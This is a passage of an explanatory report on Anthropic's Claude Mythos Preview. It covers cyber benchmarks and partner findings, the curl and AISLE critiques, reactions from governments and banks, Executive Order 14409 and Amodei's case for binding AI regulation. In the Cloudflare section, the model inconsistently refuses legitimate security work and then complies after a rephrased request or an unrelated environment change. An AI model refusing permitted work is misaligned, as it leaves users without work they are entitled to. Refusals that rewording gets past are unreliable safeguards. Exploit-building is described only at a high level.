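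Epoch AI's analysis is independent of Anthropic, but some of its data came from Anthropic. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Anthropic created SCONE-bench and ran its own models on ExploitBench, though ExploitBench's creators checked those runs. Of the four sources, Anthropic had the least involvement in AISI's ranges, where Mythos Preview also led. Epoch AI left out the "Cooling Tower" result because AISI had not published an average number of steps for it.

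### More flaws, and more money spent looking

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which also rewards exploitation. In a version Anthropic published in June, Mythos Preview crashed 76.7% of the targets and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%, a much smaller gap than on the exploit benchmarks.

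Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, from 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview on their software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Both figures were likely to rise, because flaws often enter the catalogue some time after they are discovered.

Either a more skilled model or a longer search would produce such a spike in the CVE count. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total. With that much more computing time, older models might have found many of the same flaws. The CVE count shows that defenders found far more flaws that spring, but not how many they found because of Mythos Preview's skill.

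Anthropic's progress report of 22 May has the same weakness. It credits the company and about 50 partners with finding more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Logan Graham, who leads this testing at Anthropic, described the partners' severity ratings as estimates. In open-source software, reviewers had confirmed only 62% of the high and critical ratings they checked.

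### What the partners reported

Mozilla's engineers fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148 after a search with Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The increase is more impressive because the first search had already led to the removal of some flaws. But the two searches may have differed in effort and method as well as in the model. Mozilla also said, in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs. However, no human team could have found them as quickly.

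In *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites and applications, describes testing Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and running other frontier models through the same system. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", but they tended to describe a bug thoughtfully and then stop, without establishing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into one serious attack. It also wrote code to trigger a suspected bug, ran it, and revised its theory if nothing happened.

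Working proof also helps with discovery, because a bug report that includes it takes much less time to check. Models asked to look for bugs will report some even when the code has none, and somebody has to read every report. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's reports had fewer hedged claims and clearer steps for reproducing the problem. Anthropic counted 2,000 bugs in Cloudflare's systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and said Cloudflare's team considered the false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

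Cloudflare's team also noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work, even though this version lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models. In one case the model refused to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but would not write a demonstration exploit until someone rephrased the request. Cloudflare concluded that any such model would need additional safeguards for public release, because the model's own refusals were too inconsistent to rely on.

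The other partners reported less about Mythos Preview in particular. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised trial attacks) in under three weeks. One of its releases contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said Mythos Preview had helped it find "additional opportunities" to strengthen well-tested code and was better than earlier models, but this doesn't show how much better. All the partners had received free credits from Anthropic, and Epoch AI advises against treating them as neutral.

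A team of ten experts at XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer with access to the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. As The Decoder describes XBOW's chart, the odds of finding a flaw were about 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview (roughly 92%) and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5 (roughly 88%).

Mythos Preview was also expensive. XBOW found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often did as well or better at lower cost, and recommended using several models together. It rated Mythos Preview only fair to mediocre on some judgement tasks, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. But Mythos Preview found real flaws in Chrome's V8 sandbox, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. A defender with a fixed budget might therefore choose GPT-5.5 for routine work and Mythos Preview for the hardest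 targets.

### The curl scan

The best-known disappointment came from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says he was offered access to the model, waited for weeks, and then accepted someone else's offer to run the scan for him. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

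Curl's security team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities and rated it low in severity. Three were false positives that pointed to behaviour curl already documents, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. In its review, Epoch AI counted four false positives, one more than Stenberg did. The Mythos report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and almost none of them were false alarms.

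Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that curl is a single project.

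Curl is a hard test because developers and automated tools have searched few programs so thoroughly. Epoch AI inferred that earlier tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Another possible explanation is that the scan was weak. The scan's method note describes copies of the model reading files in parallel and checking each suspected flaw by rereading the source, whereas Anthropic and Cloudflare had the model run code to test suspected flaws. There were also more flaws to find. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Some of those may have been introduced after the May scan, and Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses.

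The curl result is evidence against a large jump in the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in code that other AI tools have already examined. It provides almost no evidence about how well the model can exploit vulnerabilities, because nobody asked it to build an attack.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

The other widely cited objection came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, many of which anyone can download. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus were among those who quoted the results.

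One of the flaws was the 17-year-old FreeBSD bug that Mythos Preview had used to take complete control of a server. The faulty function copies up to 400 bytes of network data into a space with fewer than 100 bytes free, and any excess overwrites neighbouring memory. All eight models Fort tested spotted this overflow. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 to $125 for Mythos Preview.

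The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on counters that wrap around, was much harder. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the whole chain of reasoning and proposed essentially the real fix, but another, Qwen3 32B, classified the code as robust.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added another test. A reader had pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD code, so Fort ran six models three times each on the vulnerable and corrected versions.

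| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the corrected code as safe | Fort's grade on OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. At those rates, a model checking a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, would catch all ten but also raise about 6,660 false alarms. One function is too little to estimate the real false-alarm rate, but the example shows why a model can pass Fort's first test and still be nearly useless for searching a large program.

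The main reply to AISLE is that recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the small models were told which code to look at and given hints about what was wrong, including advice to consider wraparound, the key to the OpenBSD flaw. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared finding a flaw to finding a needle in a haystack, and recognising one to telling a needle from a single straw.

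Fort had conceded most of this in the original post. He called the results an upper bound on what the small models would achieve in an unaided search, and he did not deny that Mythos Preview was highly capable. He argued that a well-designed system can narrow the search before the model sees the code, so the system matters more than the model. Cloudflare's experience partly supports him. Cloudflare found that an ordinary coding agent covered very little of a large repository. It got better results by running about fifty agents at once on narrow questions, with separate agents trying to disprove each finding. But when Cloudflare put other models into that system, Mythos Preview still did better.

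When critics pressed Fort in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he asked them to judge AISLE by the previously unknown flaws it had found in real software. That record is much stronger evidence than the small-model test. By April, AISLE had more than 180 externally confirmed CVEs in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counted three CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle. These counts are too small to rank them, and both may have had findings they could not yet publish. But AISLE had been finding serious flaws with a range of models since mid-2025, so expert teams did not need Mythos Preview to find flaws that had survived for decades.

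The small models did not find Mythos Preview's way of exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the instructions across 15 separate requests. When Fort gave the small models the same problem, several suggested other routes that looked plausible, but he did not test them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which covers AISLE's work and a second attempt to reproduce Anthropic's findings, notes that neither ruled out an advantage for Mythos Preview in building usable exploits.

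### The evidence on 10 June

Amodei could not have read Epoch AI's review when he published the essay, but most of its evidence was already public. That evidence, including results from AISI, Cloudflare and the newer benchmarks, strongly supported a large jump in exploit development. AISLE, the most prominent technical critic, did not rule out such a jump. It was less clear that Mythos Preview found many flaws that a well-funded search with older models would have missed.

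Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Cloudflare's experience supports the claim about false alarms, but the claim about severity is doubtful because Anthropic's own reviewers often had to lower the model's ratings. Even so, fewer false alarms could make a large practical difference, because by May there were too few people to check and repair the flaws.

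## How governments, banks and rivals reacted before the essay

US officials began to act on Claude Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it, before AISI had published any tests. They relied at first on Anthropic, which had briefed senior officials in advance, so their early alarm is evidence that they took the company seriously but does not independently confirm its claims. Over the next nine weeks, finance ministries, bank supervisors and security agencies prepared for attacks they expected rather than responding to any that had been carried out with the model.

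### Banks and their supervisors

On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system as a whole and was unrelated to the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

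The meeting was urgent, but most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed it on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him describing a briefing to make sure the bankers were aware of the risks. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which makes the restriction sound like a joint arrangement, although Anthropic presented it as its own decision.

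By then, Anthropic had not described any flaws in a bank's systems. The closest was a browser exploit that let a hacker's website read data from another site, which Anthropic said could be the victim's bank.

Other countries followed within days. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met the country's banks on 10 April. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury began talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and major banks. They worked through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an existing body whose members include eight of the biggest banks, four financial infrastructure providers and two insurers, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Regulators planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges on the model within two weeks, PYMNTS reported, citing the *Financial Times*.

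The most quoted remark of the period came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who said at an event in New York on 14 April that "Anthropic may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". As the "may" indicates, he had not yet reached a conclusion. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that he called on regulators to find out quickly what the model meant for them.

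Eight days later the resilience group met and announced that the financial sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group includes the banks, so it was partly judging its own members.

By mid-May the British authorities had taken a firmer position. In their *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury wrote that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. This claim goes somewhat further than AISI's results, which came from networks that nobody was defending.

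The three authorities told firms to fix flaws faster and more often, to check their suppliers and open-source software, and to practise recovering from an attack. They also warned that firms with old, unsupported systems were increasingly exposed, but explained in a note at the end that none of this was a new requirement. Two weeks later, *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the Bank and the FCA were not looking to regulate AI in the financial sector, given how fast the technology was moving. The supervisors most worried about Mythos Preview therefore relied on their existing rules.

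British banks were preparing for a model they could not use. On 29 May the Bank of England's Andrew Bailey said they still had no access to it, although Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis. Milliken's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reports that he thought the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from many countries. At his request, Anthropic had agreed to brief the board's members, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

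On 9 July, a month after the essay, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026) gave the clearest official account of the difference between risk and harm. Bailey told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that people seemed so far to have used models like Mythos mainly for defence. He said that success in simulations did not show the models could reliably attack well-defended targets, that they were expensive to run at scale, and that only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions. He did not expect these limits to last.

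Bailey also warned that fixing flaws could itself cause outages across the system, even without an attack. If AI models find far more flaws, banks and their suppliers will have to install far more patches, and quickly. Each patch can break something, and because many banks depend on the same suppliers, one failure could affect many of them.

### Critical infrastructure

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is responsible for helping power companies, hospitals and water utilities defend their networks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that Anthropic had briefed CISA on Mythos Preview but that the agency had not received the model, though other parts of the government were further ahead.

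| US body | Relevant job | Position in late April |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Electronic intelligence; protecting classified systems | Using the model |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Testing AI models | Reportedly testing it |
| Treasury | Financial system | Negotiating access |
| CISA | Civilian government networks and infrastructure | Briefed, no access |

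It is unclear why CISA did not get access to the model, but the agency was poorly equipped to use it anyway. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had also never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source told Axios that companies were no longer sure whom to share threat information with.

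Kemba Walden (2026) took the alarmed side in *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready*. She is a former acting national cyber director, the White House official who coordinates cyber policy. The headline's "nearly anything" is too strong, since Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remotely reachable flaws it found in the Linux kernel. "We aren't ready" is easier to defend, at least for infrastructure, where the responsible agency was shrinking and had no access to the model.

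### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An earlier contract dispute helps explain the US military's response. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, were renegotiating the terms of the military's use of Claude. The department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of autonomous weapons.

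After the talks broke down, the department moved in February to cut Anthropic off and to make its own suppliers do the same, and it declared the company a "supply chain risk". The label normally means that a supplier is open to compromise or coercion. *Setting AI Rules of Engagement*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that the government had historically kept it for foreign adversaries, including Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky Lab. Some defence officials argued that Anthropic had shown it might be unavailable when the military needed it, which the company denied, but nobody suggested that a foreign government controlled it.

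President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced on social media that they were banning federal use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a federal appeals court declined for now to suspend the designation.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was using Mythos Preview by mid-April despite the ban. One source said that others in the department were using it too. It is not known how the NSA used the model. At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

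On 17 April, Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss government use of the model, and both sides called the meeting productive. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, its chief AI officer told Axios for *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

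Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, had to defend this position in public. On 1 May he said that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. Later that month he said the department would stop using Anthropic as a vendor within six months, but he considered studying Mythos to find and patch the government's own flaws a different matter. "We've never seen this before," he said of a model so good at both finding and exploiting flaws, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won’t be DOD vendor*.

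Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" and had no reason to help Anthropic sell anything. His concession is therefore better evidence that officials found the model's abilities real than anything a paying partner said.

The dispute also left Anthropic with few supporters in the administration. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a long conflict could become "a massive liability" for national security. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, a June essay on AI policy, reports that many in Washington saw the arrival of Mythos so soon after the dispute as a private company's move against the government. The lawsuits and the resentment were still going on when Anthropic released its next models.

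### The sceptics

Anthropic was asking people to believe a frightening claim about a product they could not examine, after years of warning about the dangers of AI. David Sacks, Trump's former White House adviser on AI and still a member of the president's science council, said the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. Others recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had described its model GPT-2 as too powerful for general release. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment* mentions this comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "fear-based marketing" but acknowledged that some of the concerns were real.

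These arguments concern Anthropic's credibility. They were strongest in the first days, when there was little other evidence, and weakened as AISI and others published their own results.

Sacks made a better argument after AISI reported at the end of April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of its simulated network attacks. "Mythos is not magic. It's not a doomsday device," he wrote in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI not a doomsday device in cybersecurity, says David Sacks*. He called it the first of many models that could automate such work, and expected every frontier model, including the Chinese ones, to be able to do so within about six months. He argued that the models did not create any flaws, since "the bugs are already in the code", and that finding and patching them would leave software stronger. He predicted a large round of upgrades, followed by a new balance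 between AI-assisted attack and defence.

Michael made a similar argument at a conference on 7 May, calling Mythos "just slightly ahead" of models that OpenAI, xAI and Google would release within a year or so, according to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense* (2026). On this view, the government's problem was cybersecurity in general rather than Mythos in particular. His colleague Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, said AI could find and fix bad code in "minutes to seconds", while people needed days or weeks.

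GPT-5.5 was not as close to Mythos Preview as Sacks supposed, but his forecast of when such models would become common was nearly the same as Anthropic's, which was 6 to 12 months. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. If such models will soon be common, holding one back gives defenders only a little more time, and Sacks concluded that defenders should get the tools as quickly as possible. The same forecast can also support rules for every developer, since one company's restraint does not bind the rest.

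Sacks complained that Anthropic's restrictions were keeping the model from the people who needed it, and wrote that OpenAI's version "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". But OpenAI had restrictions too. It made GPT-5.5 generally available but offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted defenders, and still blocked tasks such as stealing passwords, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

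The optimists' case was weakest on the speed of repair. Sutton's "minutes to seconds" was a hope, and by late May maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Technical experts were divided too. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Daniel Stenberg of curl was also unimpressed by how well the model found flaws, while results from Seunghyun Lee's ExploitBench suggested it was good at exploiting them. Stenberg and Lee could both be right because they assessed different abilities.

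James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at CEPA, rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons. "Mythos does not create existential risk," he wrote. "No AI product does." He wanted governments to deter attackers by breaking up criminal and state hacking groups and punishing those responsible, which he thought they should have been doing for a decade. But he thought the disruption might become "intolerable", and hoped this would finally make people take security seriously. His view of the risk to banks and infrastructure is therefore not far from Amodei's, even though he rejects the larger claims.

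### Executive Order 14409

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing at the start of his second term, but by early May 2026 his administration was considering its own tests. It called in the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to discuss Mythos Preview, and proposed mandatory vetting of new models, similar to drug approval, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes this change to Mythos. It also reports that the White House opposed, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120.

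Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) likewise attributes the delay to worries about regulation. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409. Anthropic announced its expansion of Project Glasswing the same day.

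The order's main provision, on testing before release, gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to select those partners.

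The order's approach is close to what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, but it would add a government test and let officials help decide who gets early access.

Participation is voluntary. Clause 3(c) of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use this section to create a licence, but the order does not change the powers agencies already have under other laws. *Leviathan Waking* argued that even the voluntary scheme amounted in practice to licensing, because a company that ignored it would be taking a serious political risk.

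The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue instructions for protecting civilian government systems and to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. This addressed the backlog of repairs directly, but the order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, also noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

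The order mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic, but the May meeting, the timing and the order's focus on hacking together make it hard to doubt that Mythos Preview was a major cause. The White House was keen to play down the order, and said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

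In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill for a national AI framework. The law firm Pillsbury says it would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Congressional Research Service lists security testing of frontier models among the bill's subjects. OpenAI also published a policy blueprint that month. When Amodei's essay appeared, outside testing of frontier models was already a mainstream proposal in Washington. The order had given the government no new power to block a release, but Amodei went on to ask for one.

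## The essay's argument from Mythos Preview to binding regulation

Executive Order 14409 let developers decide whether to release their models. Eight days later, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

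Claude Mythos Preview is central to the argument but takes up very little of the essay. Amodei discusses it in one paragraph of the introduction, where he cites no test results and describes none of the flaws the model found. The rest of the essay covers five policy areas, including taxes, drug approval, civil liberties and foreign policy. In the part on regulation, he never names the model and says only that "now the risks are clearly here".

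Amodei starts from a timing problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators often know too little about a new technology to write good rules, and by the time they understand its effects, it may be too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act destructively on its own, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. Amodei argues that rules written then would probably have burdened developers and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

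Amodei concludes that transparency legislation was the right policy for those years. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents, which gives lawmakers evidence for more precise rules later. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei argues that Mythos Preview has since confirmed one of the risks, that biological risks may follow soon, and that AI systems acting outside human control may come not long after. He therefore considers disclosure no longer enough and says the government needs the power to stop a dangerous model.

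But the essay gives two reasons for the earlier caution. In the part on regulation, Amodei presents transparency as the right choice given what people knew. In the introduction, he writes that such measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible", because most policymakers were unconvinced. Mythos Preview supplied missing knowledge about the risks if the first reason is correct, and missing political will if the second is. His earlier statements suggest that both mattered.

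### Earlier positions

Amodei first asked for binding rules almost three years before the essay. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate subcommittee, he compared AI models to cars and airplanes and proposed requiring new models to pass safety tests during development and before release. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also predicted that within two to three years people might be able to use AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Mythos Preview arrived within that period, but the danger it demonstrated was in cybersecurity.

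In 2024 Anthropic opposed much of SB 1047, a California bill that would have introduced binding rules. The bill required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, and it let the state sue over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred. In a July letter to the chair of a legislative committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for a state agency to know which precautions worked. It wanted the state to hold developers liable after a catastrophe instead, with an exception allowing earlier action against imminent catastrophic risks. But Anthropic also wrote that private companies do not have adequate incentives to manage these risks by themselves.

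Legislators adopted many of the changes. In an August letter signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established, as they are in aerospace. Newsom vetoed the bill, which Amodei's essay mistakenly calls a law.

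The essay appeared nearly 22 months later, roughly on that schedule. But the letter's condition was that the industry should know how to manage the risks, and Mythos Preview showed only that one of them had become real. In the proposal it published with the essay, Anthropic still described the evaluation and governance of frontier AI as "young". The company argued that waiting for perfect policy would mean having no policy during a critical period. That argument is reasonable, but it differs from the one the company made in 2024.

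Anthropic had also acknowledged the limits of transparency well before Mythos Preview. Its October 2024 *The case for targeted regulation* warned that under a rule that required only disclosure, companies could declare very weak safety practices. It urged governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model.

Even so, Amodei kept asking mainly for transparency. In June 2025 he proposed federal disclosure rules as an alternative to a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still called for transparency legislation and export controls, as UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* notes. He returned to binding rules within the next five months, which fits his account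 of what Mythos Preview changed.

### What Amodei asked for

The essay proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- biological weapons
- loss of control, which means AI systems acting outside their developers' control
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three risks

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would have to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would also have to report safety incidents promptly.

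The details are in the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) wrote mainly for the US federal government.

| Subject | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Risk reports | At least every six months |
| System cards | For a general release of a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, in one of the four areas |
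| Outside evaluation | At least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Civil penalties | Rising with repeated violations and with global annual revenue; no sum or percentage given |

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so the computing threshold is ten million billion billion operations. The financial thresholds exempt small companies. Anthropic expects that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case the law might need a threshold based on what models can do. Anthropic had requested the same 15-day limit in 2024, when SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours.

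Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer. They would read its unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish their own assessment. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic has already tried a voluntary version of this kind of review. It gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

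Anthropic's framework is much less definite about the blocking power than Amodei's essay is. The framework lists "possible approaches" and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter one. In the main version, a government agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that a model, as deployed and with its safeguards on, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

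Optional safeguards could require the agency to sue for each remedy, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the listed violations rather than on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic had practical reasons to worry about favouritism after its dispute with the Pentagon. But an agency that cannot use its own judgement depends heavily on outside evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of such evaluators does not yet exist.

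Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws on catastrophic AI risk unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Quartz described this as joining an existing dispute over whether federal or state rules should apply.

In its summary of the framework, Anthropic cites Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of high-severity flaws as evidence of a trend that calls for regulation, though the framework itself never mentions the model. The proposals that follow most directly from those discoveries are in the framework's second half, which concerns public investment in defence. Anthropic wants governments to pay for maintaining open-source software and to set binding patching schedules for critical infrastructure. It also wants the national cybersecurity agency to have enough money to handle 10 to 100 times the current number of vulnerability reports, with a turnaround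 of less than seven days. These measures would help defenders whichever company's model found the flaws, and governments could adopt them without the power to block a model's release.

### The comparison with aircraft

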